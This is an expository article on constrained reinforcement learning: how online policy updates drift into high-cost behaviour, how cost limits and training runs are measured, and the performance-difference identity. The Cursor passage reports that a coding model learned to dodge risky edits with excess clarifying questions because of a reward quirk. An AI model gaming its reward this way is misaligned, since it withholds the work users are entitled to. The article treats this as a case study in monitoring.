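# Distributional shift into unsafe, high-cost behaviour during online constrained reinforcement learning

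## How a learning policy drifts into high-cost behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, after it acts, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which rises when something unsafe happens, and a limit that the cost has to stay under. For example, a warehouse robot might earn reward for each parcel it delivers and incur cost for each shelf it hits.

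The agent has to learn from experience how to stay under the cost limit. In online learning, the agent acts and trains at the same time, so each policy update also changes the experience it gets next. An agent can therefore stay within the limit for a long period of training, then exceed it after a few more updates, in situations where the algorithm has almost no data.

### The constrained problem

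At each step the agent is in some state, which for a robot might consist of its position, joint angles and speed. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. An episode is a sequence of steps from a starting state to a stopping point. The policy, usually a neural network, gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. During training, the algorithm repeatedly collects a batch of data and makes a small change to the network's parameters, called a policy update.

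The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, measure a policy by its expected discounted reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the average runs over the sequences of states and actions that $\pi$ produces, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. Putting the cost at each step in place of the reward gives the expected cost, $J_C(\pi)$. The problem is then

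$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit, a number that the people running the training choose. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit. A policy that is within all of them is feasible, and the amount by which a policy exceeds a limit is its violation.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drop the discount and simply add up the costs of an episode. This makes the limit easier to read. If each unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 10 allows ten unsafe steps per episode on average. The "on average" matters a good deal: a policy that does no harm in 99 episodes and runs up a cost of 1,000 in the hundredth still meets that limit. (Some variants of the model limit the worst episodes instead.)

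One could also subtract the cost from the reward and run ordinary reinforcement learning, but Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can tell before the run which penalty size corresponds to the safety they want. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

Two more quantities come up constantly in this field. The visitation distribution records how often a policy visits each state, with later steps discounted:

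$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\left[p_0(s) + \gamma\, p_1(s) + \gamma^2 p_2(s) + \cdots\right],$$

where $p_t(s)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$. (The letter $d$ clashes with the cost limit; the superscript tells them apart.) The advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how much more reward action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the policy's average there, assuming that the agent goes back to following $\pi$ afterwards. The cost advantage is the same thing for cost, so a positive value marks an action as more dangerous than what the policy usually does in that state. The assumption about what happens afterwards is easy to forget. A cost advantage describes a future under the old policy, and an update replaces the old policy.

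On-policy algorithms learn only from data that the current policy has just produced, while off-policy algorithms also reuse data from earlier policies. This reuse greatly reduces the amount of interaction needed with the environment, but some of the data then reflect behaviour that the agent has since changed. On-policy data have a milder version of the same problem, because each update changes the policy that produced them.

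### Cost drift

Cost drift is a change in the distribution of costs caused by policy updates, which alter the agent's actions and the states it visits. An update can make a dangerous action more likely in a state the agent already visits. The old data usually contain some evidence of the danger, because the agent will have tried the action occasionally. An update can also send the agent into states it seldom or never reached before, where even ordinary actions are costly. The old data may contain nothing useful about these states.

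A toy calculation shows how fast the second kind of change can be. Suppose a robot reaches a ledge only if it chooses "forward" for its first ten moves in an episode, reaching the ledge costs 20, and the limit on expected cost is 1 per episode. A policy that chooses "forward" half the time reaches the ledge in about one episode in a thousand, for an expected cost of 0.02. If moving forward earns reward, and a few updates raise its probability to 0.8, the robot reaches the ledge in about 11% of episodes and its expected cost is 2.1, about twice the limit. A 1.6-fold increase in the probability of going forward has made visits to the ledge about 110 times as frequent. Under the first policy, a batch of 500 episodes had a 61% chance of containing no visits to the ledge.

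*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) describes the underlying difficulty as a circular dependency. Checking whether a policy is safe requires knowing which states it will visit, but those states depend on the policy. The paper's solution is to list the safe actions in every safety-critical state beforehand. This works in the small grid worlds of its experiments, but it assumes someone can label the dangers before the agent encounters them.

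### Other things that go by the name of distributional shift

The term "distributional shift" covers several different problems. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) complain, with some justification, that authors use it inconsistently. They would keep it for cases where part of the process that generates the data has changed: the starting states, the observations, the way the agent's choices turn into actions, the dynamics of the environment, or the reward. Ordinary policy updates don't count, so cost drift isn't a distributional shift by their definition. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the distinction is useful to anyone running a training job.

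A policy can become unsafe because its environment changes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that adapts too slowly to unfamiliar conditions and crashes. A policy can also be safe in training but unsafe in a new setting. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight safe-learning algorithms on simulated diabetes management and found that policies within their limits during training frequently broke safety requirements on patients they had not seen. In cases like these, the old data are wrong for the new conditions or the new patient. Under cost drift, the recorded steps are still accurate, but the learner lacks the ones it now needs. Smaller policy updates reduce cost drift, but they don't help when the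 environment itself has changed, as when a road ices over.

The other related problem is the gap between a fixed dataset and later use. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns only from previously collected data and never interacts with the environment. The resulting policy will visit different states from those in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this mismatch has no effect during training, because training never evaluates the policy outside the recorded states. Its effects first appear at deployment. In online learning, an agent that overestimates an action's value can correct the error by trying the action and observing the result.

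Trying an action to learn its reward does little harm, but trying an unsafe action to learn its cost means having the accident. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that constrained methods in general implicitly assume an agent learns to be safe by experiencing violations. This describes methods that learn their cost estimates from scratch well, but it applies less well where engineers supply a safe controller or a list of forbidden actions in advance.

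*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a related problem, in which an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour cause the shift. Its main example is a content recommender that changes its own user population. The concern is that a learner might have an incentive to cause the shift, because a changed population is easier to score well on. Cost drift can occur without this incentive, purely as a side effect of getting better at the task.

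"Hazardous distributional shift" is a reasonable description of cost drift that ends above the limit, but most of the literature uses the terms constraint violation during training or unsafe exploration. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) lists two related problems, safe exploration (exploratory actions with harmful or irrecoverable results) and robustness to distributional shift (bad decisions on unfamiliar inputs). Cost drift involves both, since the agent's own learning makes the inputs unfamiliar.

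### The Ant-Circle run

The experiments of Achiam and colleagues provide an early and clear example. The agent was a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", with 32 numbers describing its state and eight controlling its joints. It earned the most reward by running fast along a circle of radius 10, but it was supposed to stay within 3 units of the centre line. Each step outside this strip cost 1, and the cost limit was 10. The strip had no walls, so only the cost could keep the ant inside. About four-fifths of the circle lies outside the strip, so reward and cost conflict sharply as soon as the ant can run.

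One method in the comparison penalised cost with a multiplier that rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. With this method, the ant stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, or some 35 million steps at 100,000 steps per iteration. Around then the ant learned to run, and its cost spiked.

Achiam and colleagues' explanation is that a new skill can raise the penalty needed faster than the algorithm raises the penalty it applies. The multiplier responds only to violations that have already happened, so nothing had pushed it up during the hundreds of low-cost iterations. It also seems likely, though this goes a little beyond what they write, that those iterations were poor evidence of safety. An ant that can barely walk seldom reaches the edge of the strip, so its low cost mostly reflected its lack of ability, even though the cost curve alone would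 have suggested a policy that respected the limit.

This example shows that cost drift happens, but not how often, because the curve averages ten runs of a single simulated task. The plotted cost also includes a learned estimate of the chance of leaving the strip within the next 20 steps, so the spike isn't a pure count of unsafe steps. The penalty method was the baseline in a paper that proposed a competitor, constrained policy optimisation, which held the cost close to the limit on the same task. Still, the comparison looks fairly careful, because both methods used the same kind of policy update, and the team tried two speeds for the penalty and reported the better one. An even faster penalty might have flattened the spike, though the team warns that a penalty that reacts too strongly makes the agent overcautious.

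### Why the final policy is not the whole story

In the same experiments, the penalty method usually produced a final policy that met its limit. Testing only that policy would have revealed few problems, and this would be a reasonable way to judge the method in a simulator, where an ant leaving its strip causes no harm.

On a real machine, a spike in cost means that harmful events have occurred. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) mention collisions in autonomous driving and injury to workers or damage to equipment in robotics, and they say the danger arises when the agent explores new states or actions. Some of this damage is permanent, such as glasses broken before the policy learns to handle them carefully. Ray and colleagues therefore want evaluations to count all of the agent's experience in training, not just its behaviour in separate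 tests.

In November 2026, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* still described existing constrained methods as generally unable to guarantee that the agent meets its constraints throughout learning. Many of these methods have a theorem about the final policy, under restrictive assumptions, but the high-cost behaviour occurs earlier in training.

### The case for simulators, and its limits

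The dangerous part of training can be done in simulation, and most people already do it there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) observes that the field's most notable successes came in simulators and games. Four-legged walking is one of the most mature applications on real robots, and researchers typically trained those controllers in simulation, then ran them on the hardware without further learning. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* took the same approach with a humanoid robot and a small drone, although its subject is safety during learning. If all training worked this way, drift into high-cost behaviour would waste some computing time but hurt nobody.

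Simulators work well where the physics is well understood. For tasks that centre on people, or for very complex systems, Ray and colleagues expected in 2019 that the difficulty of building a useful simulator would push training into the real world. They named power grids, medical question-answering and recommender systems among the places where an agent's experiments could do harm. Tang and colleagues agree that an exact replica of the real world is usually impossible, but they note that collecting trial-and-error data on physical robots is often inefficient or unsafe, which is a reason to keep using an imperfect simulator for as long as possible.

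Seven years later, the prediction looks about half right. Robotics projects have mostly used simulators and recorded demonstrations, though some end with a short period of real-world learning. Software products with many users have gone further with real-world learning.

In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka Emika Panda arm to push an object past a wall, push one around an obstacle that a person kept moving, and knock a ball towards a target on uneven turf. The arm started from a policy learned from recorded demonstrations, then learned online for 50 episodes per task. The team counted failures that need a human to step in, such as a ball rolling out of bounds or a collision that would break a fragile object. They treated the object at the wall as fragile for the count, so not all of the breakage was real. Adding a learned failure predictor and a separate recovery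 policy cut these failures by 73.1% compared with the same online training without these additions, and performance rose by 11.3% on average.

That is a large improvement, but roughly a quarter of the failures remained, on tasks chosen for a laboratory bench. To train the predictor, people first had to steer the arm into a range of failures by remote control, so part of the harm happened earlier. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the randomness of exploration, and their totals don't separate accidents caused by random actions from those that followed a change in the policy. The experiment shows that online learning on hardware causes failures that somebody has to clean up, but it is weaker evidence about cost drift.

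*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions, producing a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor had already trained its autocomplete model this way, on a service that handles more than 400 million requests a day. It uses real people for the reason Ray, Achiam and Amodei had given, that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, which the team says lowers the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

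The model's behaviour still drifted. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it incurred no penalty for code it didn't write. Over successive updates, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some clarifying questions are desirable when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask them never reversed, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor's team caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. The harm was an annoyance. This wasn't constrained reinforcement learning, since Cursor describes no formal cost or cost limit, but as with the ant, each update changed the behaviour that produced the next batch of data, and here the model was serving paying customers.

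## Setting the cost limit and measuring a training run

Cursor's team noticed its model drifting because they were monitoring how often it edited code. In a constrained run, the cost serves this purpose, but people still have to decide what the cost limit covers and how to score a run that sometimes exceeds it. They should decide before training starts, because the results won't show an accident if the chosen measure averages it away.

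### What the limit covers

The default is a limit on the average cost per episode. Ray and colleagues treat the limit as the saturation point that a safety requirement usually has, where reducing the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. Researchers often seem to use a conventional limit instead. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) used a limit of 25 on all nine of its simulated tasks, which ranged from a running humanoid to a small car pressing buttons, and 25 probably isn't the saturation point for every one of them. This is harmless in a benchmark, but anyone who sets a limit of 25 on a real machine should know what damage 25 unsafe steps would do.

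The unit of the limit also needs checking. With a discount factor of 0.99, an accident at step 500 has a weight of 0.0066, so a policy can do a lot of damage late in an episode and still meet a discounted limit. Some papers state the limit per step. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) writes its limit on the discounted cost as $d/(1-\gamma)$, so a $d$ of 0.25 in its notation equals a limit of 25 in most other papers.

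The bigger problem is that a low average can hide rare disasters. Suppose one policy costs 25 in every episode, while another costs 0 in 95% of episodes and 500 in the other 5%. Both average 25, so both meet an average limit of 25. If 25 is a few scrapes and 500 is a wrecked machine, most people would want to treat these policies very differently. The second policy's risk is also easy to miss, because a batch of 20 episodes has a 36% chance of containing no high-cost episodes, in which case the measured cost is zero.

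A tail limit restricts the expensive episodes directly. The value at risk at the 5% level is the 95th percentile of episode cost. Keeping it under a threshold $b$ amounts to requiring

$$P(C \ge b) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is the cost of one episode and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. This restricts how often an episode may go badly but not how badly it may go. With $b = 30$, the erratic policy still meets the limit, because exactly 5% of its episodes cost 30 or more. It would still meet the limit if those episodes cost 50,000 each.

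Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, or of another chosen share. It is 25 for the steady policy and 500 for the erratic one, so any limit between those values separates the two policies. But estimating CVaR takes a lot of data, because only five episodes in a hundred contribute to the estimate and the next policy update changes the distribution they came from.

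Kim and Oh get around this by assuming that episode costs follow a Gaussian distribution. CVaR then depends only on the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, and for the worst 5% it is about $\mu + 2.06\sigma$. Their method met its CVaR limits in all their experiments, which covered several simulated robots and a Jackal, a small wheeled robot. But the erratic policy has a standard deviation of about 109, so the formula gives it a CVaR of 250, half the true figure. The Gaussian assumption is reasonable when an episode's cost is the sum of many small, roughly independent costs, but it is poor when the cost comes from one rare accident, and such accidents are the main reason for wanting a tail limit.

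### Replacing the tail with a mean and a standard deviation

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Their algorithm, VaR-CPO, relies on the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance:

$$P(C \ge b) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (b-\mu)^2} \quad \text{when } \mu < b.$$

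If the right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$, then so is the probability on the left. Rearranging gives a condition on the policy's mean and standard deviation,

$$\mu + k\sigma \le b, \qquad k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1}.$$

For a 5% tail, $k$ is $\sqrt{19}$, or about 4.36, so the average cost has to stay 4.36 standard deviations below the threshold.

That is a wide margin. With a threshold of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the average cost can't go above 56. If the costs were Gaussian, a margin of 1.64 standard deviations would be enough, and the average could be as high as 84. The margin also grows quickly for rarer events. $k$ is 9.95 for a 1% tail and 31.6 for a 0.1% tail, so the condition is probably impractical for one-in-a-thousand accidents.

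For the erratic policy, $\mu + k\sigma$ is exactly 500 (25 + 475), because a distribution with only two values can be the worst case, where the inequality holds with equality. The Chebyshev condition with a threshold of 30 therefore rules this policy out, even though the policy meets the value-at-risk limit that the condition replaces. The extra strictness is useful here because the variance, unlike the percentile, depends on how bad the bad episodes are.

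Training on this condition requires the variance, which isn't a sum of per-step costs. Tangri and Calliess solve this by adding the running total of cost, $y$, to the state. Without discounting, a step that costs $c$ raises the squared total from $y^2$ to $(y+c)^2$, an increase of $c^2 + 2yc$, and these increases can be summed over an episode. A cost of 1 adds 1 to the squared total at the start of an episode and 101 once the total has reached 50, so the same accident adds much more when the episode's total cost is already high.

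The algorithm uses a squared version of the condition, $k^2\sigma^2 \le (b-\mu)^2$. When the average cost is above the threshold, a policy can satisfy this version by making its average cost even higher. VaR-CPO therefore switches to an ordinary limit of $b$ on the average cost whenever the average reaches $b$, and returns to the tail condition once the average has come down. Anyone judging such a run needs to know which limit applied at each point.

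Tangri and Calliess tested VaR-CPO on IcyLake, a 4-by-4 grid of snow and ice tiles. A snow tile always costs 2. An ice tile costs 0.5, plus a 10% chance of a slip that costs another 10, so it costs 1.5 on average. Constrained policy optimisation, which limits the average cost, learned to cross the ice. VaR-CPO, which had to keep the 95th percentile of cost below 15, learned to cross the snow. Six ice tiles cost 9 on average, compared with 12 for six snow tiles, but an agent crossing six ice tiles slips at least twice on 11% of trips. Those trips cost 23 or more, so crossing the ice breaks the 95th-percentile limit. The designers built this task so that limiting the average would fail, so it shows what a tail limit is for but isn't evidence of how often the problem comes up.

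The other task, EcoAnt, uses a simulated four-legged robot with a limited battery, which was allowed to run out in at most 10% of episodes. When the battery was large enough that the untrained agent was already within this limit, VaR-CPO was the only method that never drained it during training. An agent can apparently learn to avoid some failures without experiencing them. The battery is a favourable case, though, because energy use gives a warning at every step. Constrained policy optimisation didn't get this warning. Its only cost was 1 when the battery ran out, which makes the average cost equal to the probability of failure but means that the agent has to fail in order to learn. A hazard like the ledge in the earlier toy example produces no cost until the robot reaches it, so until then the mean and variance of the cost are both zero.

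### Limits at every step, and zero violations

A limit can also apply at each step. Ray and colleagues describe a version that caps the expected cost of the policy's action separately in every state, so a policy can't make up for one very dangerous state with many safe ones. But a per-step limit doesn't limit the total cost, so a machine can still wear out from stresses that are each acceptable. It also does little to prevent actions that are harmless now but make a later accident unavoidable, such as driving fast towards a bend, unless the designer includes that danger in the cost.

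Tomashevskiy adds that per-step limits depend heavily on context. For example, a 40 mph speed limit that suits a self-driving car's test environment may be dangerously low on a highway where other cars go faster, and far too high off-road.

The strictest choice is zero violations, but papers can mean two different things by this phrase. It can mean that the agent never takes an unsafe step. If costs are never negative, this is the same as an average limit of 0, because the costs average zero only if practically all of them are zero. It can also mean that no policy during training exceeded its limit. In that sense, a run with a limit of 25 can have zero violations and still have 25 unsafe steps in every episode.

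A ban on unsafe steps prevents the agent from learning about dangers by trial and error, so somebody has to supply that knowledge beforehand. Some tasks, like driving in traffic, carry a little risk whatever the agent does, so no useful policy is feasible under a ban.

### Scoring the whole run

A training run produces hundreds or thousands of policies, so the run as a whole needs a score. Ray and colleagues propose the cost rate, which is the total cost of the run divided by the total number of steps. If $\rho_c$ is the cost rate and $T$ is the average episode length, the average cost per episode was within the limit $d$ when $\rho_c T \le d$. They count all costs, not just the excess over the limit, because they argue that equal totals usually mean equal risk.

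They admit that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that harm early in a very long run can have little effect on the rate. In a run shaped like the Ant-Circle one, with a limit of 10, episodes might cost 5 for 350 iterations and then 60 for the next 20. The average over the run would be about 8, which is below the limit even though episodes in the last 20 iterations cost six times the limit.

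Theorists have a name for a related problem, error cancellation. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, distinguish weak violation, which lets cheap episodes offset expensive ones, from strong violation, which doesn't. In terms of costs, for a run of $N$ episodes with policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$,

$$\text{weak} = \sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(J_C(\pi_t) - d\right), \qquad \text{strong} = \sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\; J_C(\pi_t) - d\right).$$

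Suppose the policies' expected costs alternate between 0 and 50, and the limit is 25. The terms of the weak sum alternate between −25 and +25, so they average zero. The strong sum counts only the +25s, which gives an average of 12.5 per episode, or 12,500 over a thousand episodes. Some algorithms have a proven bound on strong violation, but older guarantees often cover only weak violation, which a run can satisfy even if it exceeds the limit in half its episodes.

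Zuo and colleagues give automated anaesthesia as a case where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm, whatever happens in the other episodes. Ray and colleagues instead argue for counting every cost. The right choice depends on what the limit represents. Total cost is the better measure if each unit of cost is a harm in itself, like a broken glass, because the limit then only sets how much harm is acceptable. If harm begins only above the limit, as with a dose or a temperature, strong violation is better because it counts only the excess.

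Strong violation uses each policy's expected cost in the sum, so high-cost and low-cost episodes of the same policy can still cancel out. The erratic policy from before, with its 5% of episodes at 500, has an expected cost of 25 and therefore a strong violation of zero. Using each episode's recorded cost instead gives an average of 23.75 per episode, which reveals the problem. But recorded costs also make an acceptable policy look bad, since some of its episodes will exceed the average by chance. The two versions measure different things, so a report should state which one it used.

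None of these sums account for the order of unsafe steps within an episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that a long stay in a dangerous region is worse than several brief visits to its edge, which also teach the agent more about where the edge is. Their measure divides the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in an episode by the episode's length. It takes the highest value in each batch of episodes, then averages the values from the worst batches (the worst 10% in their results) within each third of the training run. Reporting each third separately prevents safe behaviour late in training from masking unsafe behaviour early on.

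In the hardest version of Eckel and colleagues' test task, a point had to find its way around a circular forbidden zone. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a rival algorithm, WCSAC, had the same cost rate, 0.11. By the last third of training, the longest unsafe stretches took up 20% of an episode for CPO and 50% for WCSAC. The true difference may be larger, because the measure takes the worst episode in each batch, and CPO's batches had ten episodes while WCSAC's had only one. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. But CPO finished with a cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5, while WCSAC finished at practically zero.

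So the longest stretch shouldn't be the only score. In three of the four versions of the task, the lowest values late in training came from a method that had settled on a short route through the forbidden zone and exceeded its cost limit. According to the paper, low, stable values together with a constant cost above the limit indicate this behaviour.

Dividing an episode's cost by its length is more helpful where episodes can end early. In a hopping-robot task, the robot fell over sooner under one method than under another, so its episodes had less time to accumulate cost and its cost curve looked safer. Dividing by length corrects for this but may overcorrect, because a robot that falls after five steps, all of them unsafe, gets the worst possible score. Plotting episode length next to episode cost is another easy way to spot the problem.

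Belouadah and colleagues define violation frequency as the share of training epochs (rounds of data collection and updating) in which the average episode cost exceeds the limit. Their second measure, time to safety, is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit. The third, reward preservation, is how much reward the policy keeps while it recovers. They include it because an agent can always become safe by no longer attempting the task. They count violation frequency only after the first 30% of training. This suits a study of how an algorithm behaves near its limit, but it is a strange choice for anyone worried about real accidents, because the on-policy methods in Eckel and colleagues' experiments generally had their longest unsafe stretches in the first third of training.

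The table applies several of these measures to three invented runs of 100 epochs with a limit of 25 and episodes of equal length.

| Measure | Cost 25 throughout | Cost alternates between 50 and 0 | Cost 50 for 50 epochs, then 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Weak violation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong violation per episode | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Violation frequency after the first 30% | 0% | 50% | 29% |
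| Mean time to safety | no violations | 1 epoch | 50 epochs |

The run that spent its first half at twice the limit has a lower violation frequency than the alternating run, mostly because the count starts late. No single row is enough to judge a run. A log of the cost at every step, with markers for where episodes begin and end, is enough to calculate all of these measures afterwards, but a log of only the average for each epoch is not.

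Sampling error also matters, particularly close to the limit. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds its cost limit below every agent that stays within it, with some allowance for noise when they compare whole algorithms. In Belouadah and colleagues' results for a car steering towards goals, a standard penalty method earned a reward of 27.7 at a cost of 26.8 ± 2.0, while their own method earned 27.1 at a cost of 24.0. The penalty method doesn't qualify because its cost is over the limit of 25, but its range of uncertainty includes 25. Five more training runs might well reverse the ranking.

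### Telling cost drift from a changed environment

When the cost rises during a run, the agent may have learned to visit more dangerous states, or the environment may have changed, for example because a brake has worn, someone has polished the floor, or different people are using the service. Smaller policy updates help only in the first case, so it matters which has happened.

The probability of an episode is a product of three kinds of factor,

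$$p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\, p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),$$

and policy updates change only $\pi$. This suggests a simple test. Save a policy, record its cost over a good number of episodes, and run the same policy again when the cost goes up. If the saved policy's cost is the same as before while the current policy's cost has risen, the updates are the likely cause. If the saved policy's cost has moved as well, something other than the updates has probably changed.

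The saved copy has to include everything that affects behaviour, such as the exploration noise level and any rescaling of the inputs, which many training programs keep adjusting. The cost function must also stay the same. Part of the cost in the Ant-Circle run came from a learned predictor, and retraining such a predictor can change an old policy's cost even when nothing else has changed. The saved policy should be one that was within its cost limit, because the test repeats whatever that policy did.

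The number of episodes needed to detect a change in average cost depends on how much the cost varies between episodes. For a change of 10 to equal two standard errors, a policy with a standard deviation of 10 needs about eight episodes before the change and eight after. The erratic policy, with a standard deviation of 109, needs about 950 before and 950 after. Running that many episodes on hardware will often be impractical, which is another reason to prefer policies with steady costs.

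Even if a saved policy's cost hasn't changed when it is re-run, the machine may have. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study changes they call dormant, in which part of the machine has degraded but the current policy never uses that part, so its data have exactly the same distribution as before. Re-running that policy can't reveal the change, however many times it is done. This makes cost drift harder to diagnose, because the saved policy is usually the more cautious one. If a slow robot never brakes hard, re-running its policy won't show that the brakes have worn, and a faster policy's crash will be wrongly attributed to the updates. Saving policies at regular intervals helps, since the most recent one within its cost limit will have used more of the machine.

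Nguyen and Huynh's solution is to probe the machine with short diagnostic sequences, each exciting one mechanism, and compare the response with what a healthy and a faulty machine would produce. Their method assumes that at most one mechanism has changed. Probing also carries some risk, because testing the brakes means braking hard, which a cautious policy avoids for good reason.

The test can also mislead in the other direction. Tomashevskiy separates changes with an external cause from changes that the learning agent causes. If the agent's new driving style wore the brakes, the old policy will also cost more when it runs again. The test will correctly show that the environment changed, but not that the agent changed it. Something similar would happen with a service whose users had adapted to a previous version of the model.

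Even a clear result doesn't show where the change came from, and Wibowo and colleagues describe identifying the source from interaction data alone as an open problem. In practice, an engineer inspects the machine to find it.

Another option is to look for changes in the data that the current policy already produces. *DARLING* (2026) describes an algorithm that runs statistical change detectors on the rewards from one state–action pair at a time. Once the state and action are fixed, the policy no longer affects the rewards, so their distribution stays the same unless the environment changes. The same reasoning applies to costs. However, each detector adds its own chance of a false alarm. With 5,000 detectors, each can have a false-alarm probability of only 1 in 100,000 if the total is to stay under 5%. The approach also needs repeated visits to the same or similar situations, and a drifting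 policy visits the old ones less and less often.

All of these checks should begin before the reward falls. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a policy can become unsafe after a change in the environment before its long-run performance drops noticeably, and that slow recovery can bring bursts of unsafe behaviour. Re-running a saved policy on a schedule takes some training time, but it may reveal the change earlier. Tomashevskiy also proposes limiting the time an agent takes to adapt, as well as its cost.

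### When the cost function is wrong

All of this assumes that the cost function assigns cost to the right things. Ray and colleagues discuss the obvious objection that people can make the same mistakes with cost functions as with reward functions, where bad design leads agents to behave in unsafe ways that score well. A designer might, for instance, forget to assign a cost to some kind of harm. On this view, constrained reinforcement learning only moves the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another.

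They reply that constraints are compatible with the usual remedy, because techniques for learning a reward function from human judgements can also learn a cost function. They also conjecture that keeping the "don'ts" separate from the "dos" makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. A reward function for assembling one product may help little with another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

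This is a good argument for a separate cost function, and the point about reuse is fairly convincing for simple physical harms. But it doesn't really answer the objection, and they offered no experiment to test the conjecture. A learned cost function can leave out a harm just as a handwritten one can, particularly a harm that none of the human judges had seen. An online learner makes this more likely, because its updates take it to situations that nobody considered when writing the cost function or labelling the examples.

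None of the measures in the table capture a harm that the cost function omits. The best protection is probably monitoring like Cursor's, such as a count of incidents recorded by people or instruments outside the training loop and never used to train the agent. If incidents increase while the measured cost stays flat, the cost function is the first thing to check.

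## Calculating how far one update can move the cost

A count of accidents reveals a problem only after the harm has happened. Ideally, the people running the training would know how an update will change the cost before they apply it, but at that point all their data come from the old policy. An exact formula for the change in cost exists, but it requires knowing how often the new policy will visit each state, which the old data don't include.

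### The performance-difference identity

Let $\pi$ be the old policy, $\pi'$ the new one, and $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$ the old policy's cost advantage. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gave an identity for the difference in reward between two policies. It holds equally for costs:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\,\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,\frac{A_C^{\pi}(s,a)}{1-\gamma}.$$

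The change in cost equals the old policy's average cost advantage over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes there, times $1/(1-\gamma)$. This factor is needed because the visitation distribution sums to 1, while the discount weights over an endless episode sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The proof is short. Let $V(s)$ be the old policy's expected future cost from state $s$. The advantage of an action is the cost of the step, plus $\gamma V$ at the next state, minus $V$ at the present state, averaged over what the environment might do. Adding these terms along an episode of the new policy gives

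$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left[c_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right] = \sum_t \gamma^t c_t - V(s_0),$$

because every $V$ except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. On average, the first term on the right is the new policy's cost. The second is the old policy's cost, since both policies begin from the same starting states.

The identity is exact however different the two policies are. Each advantage under the old policy measures the effect of taking one action and then returning to that policy, but adding up the advantages at every state the new policy reaches accounts for the new policy's later actions too.

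### Using the old states instead

The surrogate keeps the formula but averages over the old policy's states:

$$L_C(\pi') = J_C(\pi) + \sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,\frac{A_C^{\pi}(s,a)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The change in actions is easy to correct. The calculation weights each record of an action by the ratio $\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$, so if the new policy takes an action twice as often in a state, each record of it counts twice. Multiplying these ratios along each whole episode would also correct the change in states on average, but the weights quickly become extreme. In the earlier example of a ledge ten forward moves away, an episode that reached the ledge would get a weight of about 110.

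Subtracting the surrogate from the true cost leaves

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \left(d^{\pi'}(s) - d^{\pi}(s)\right)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

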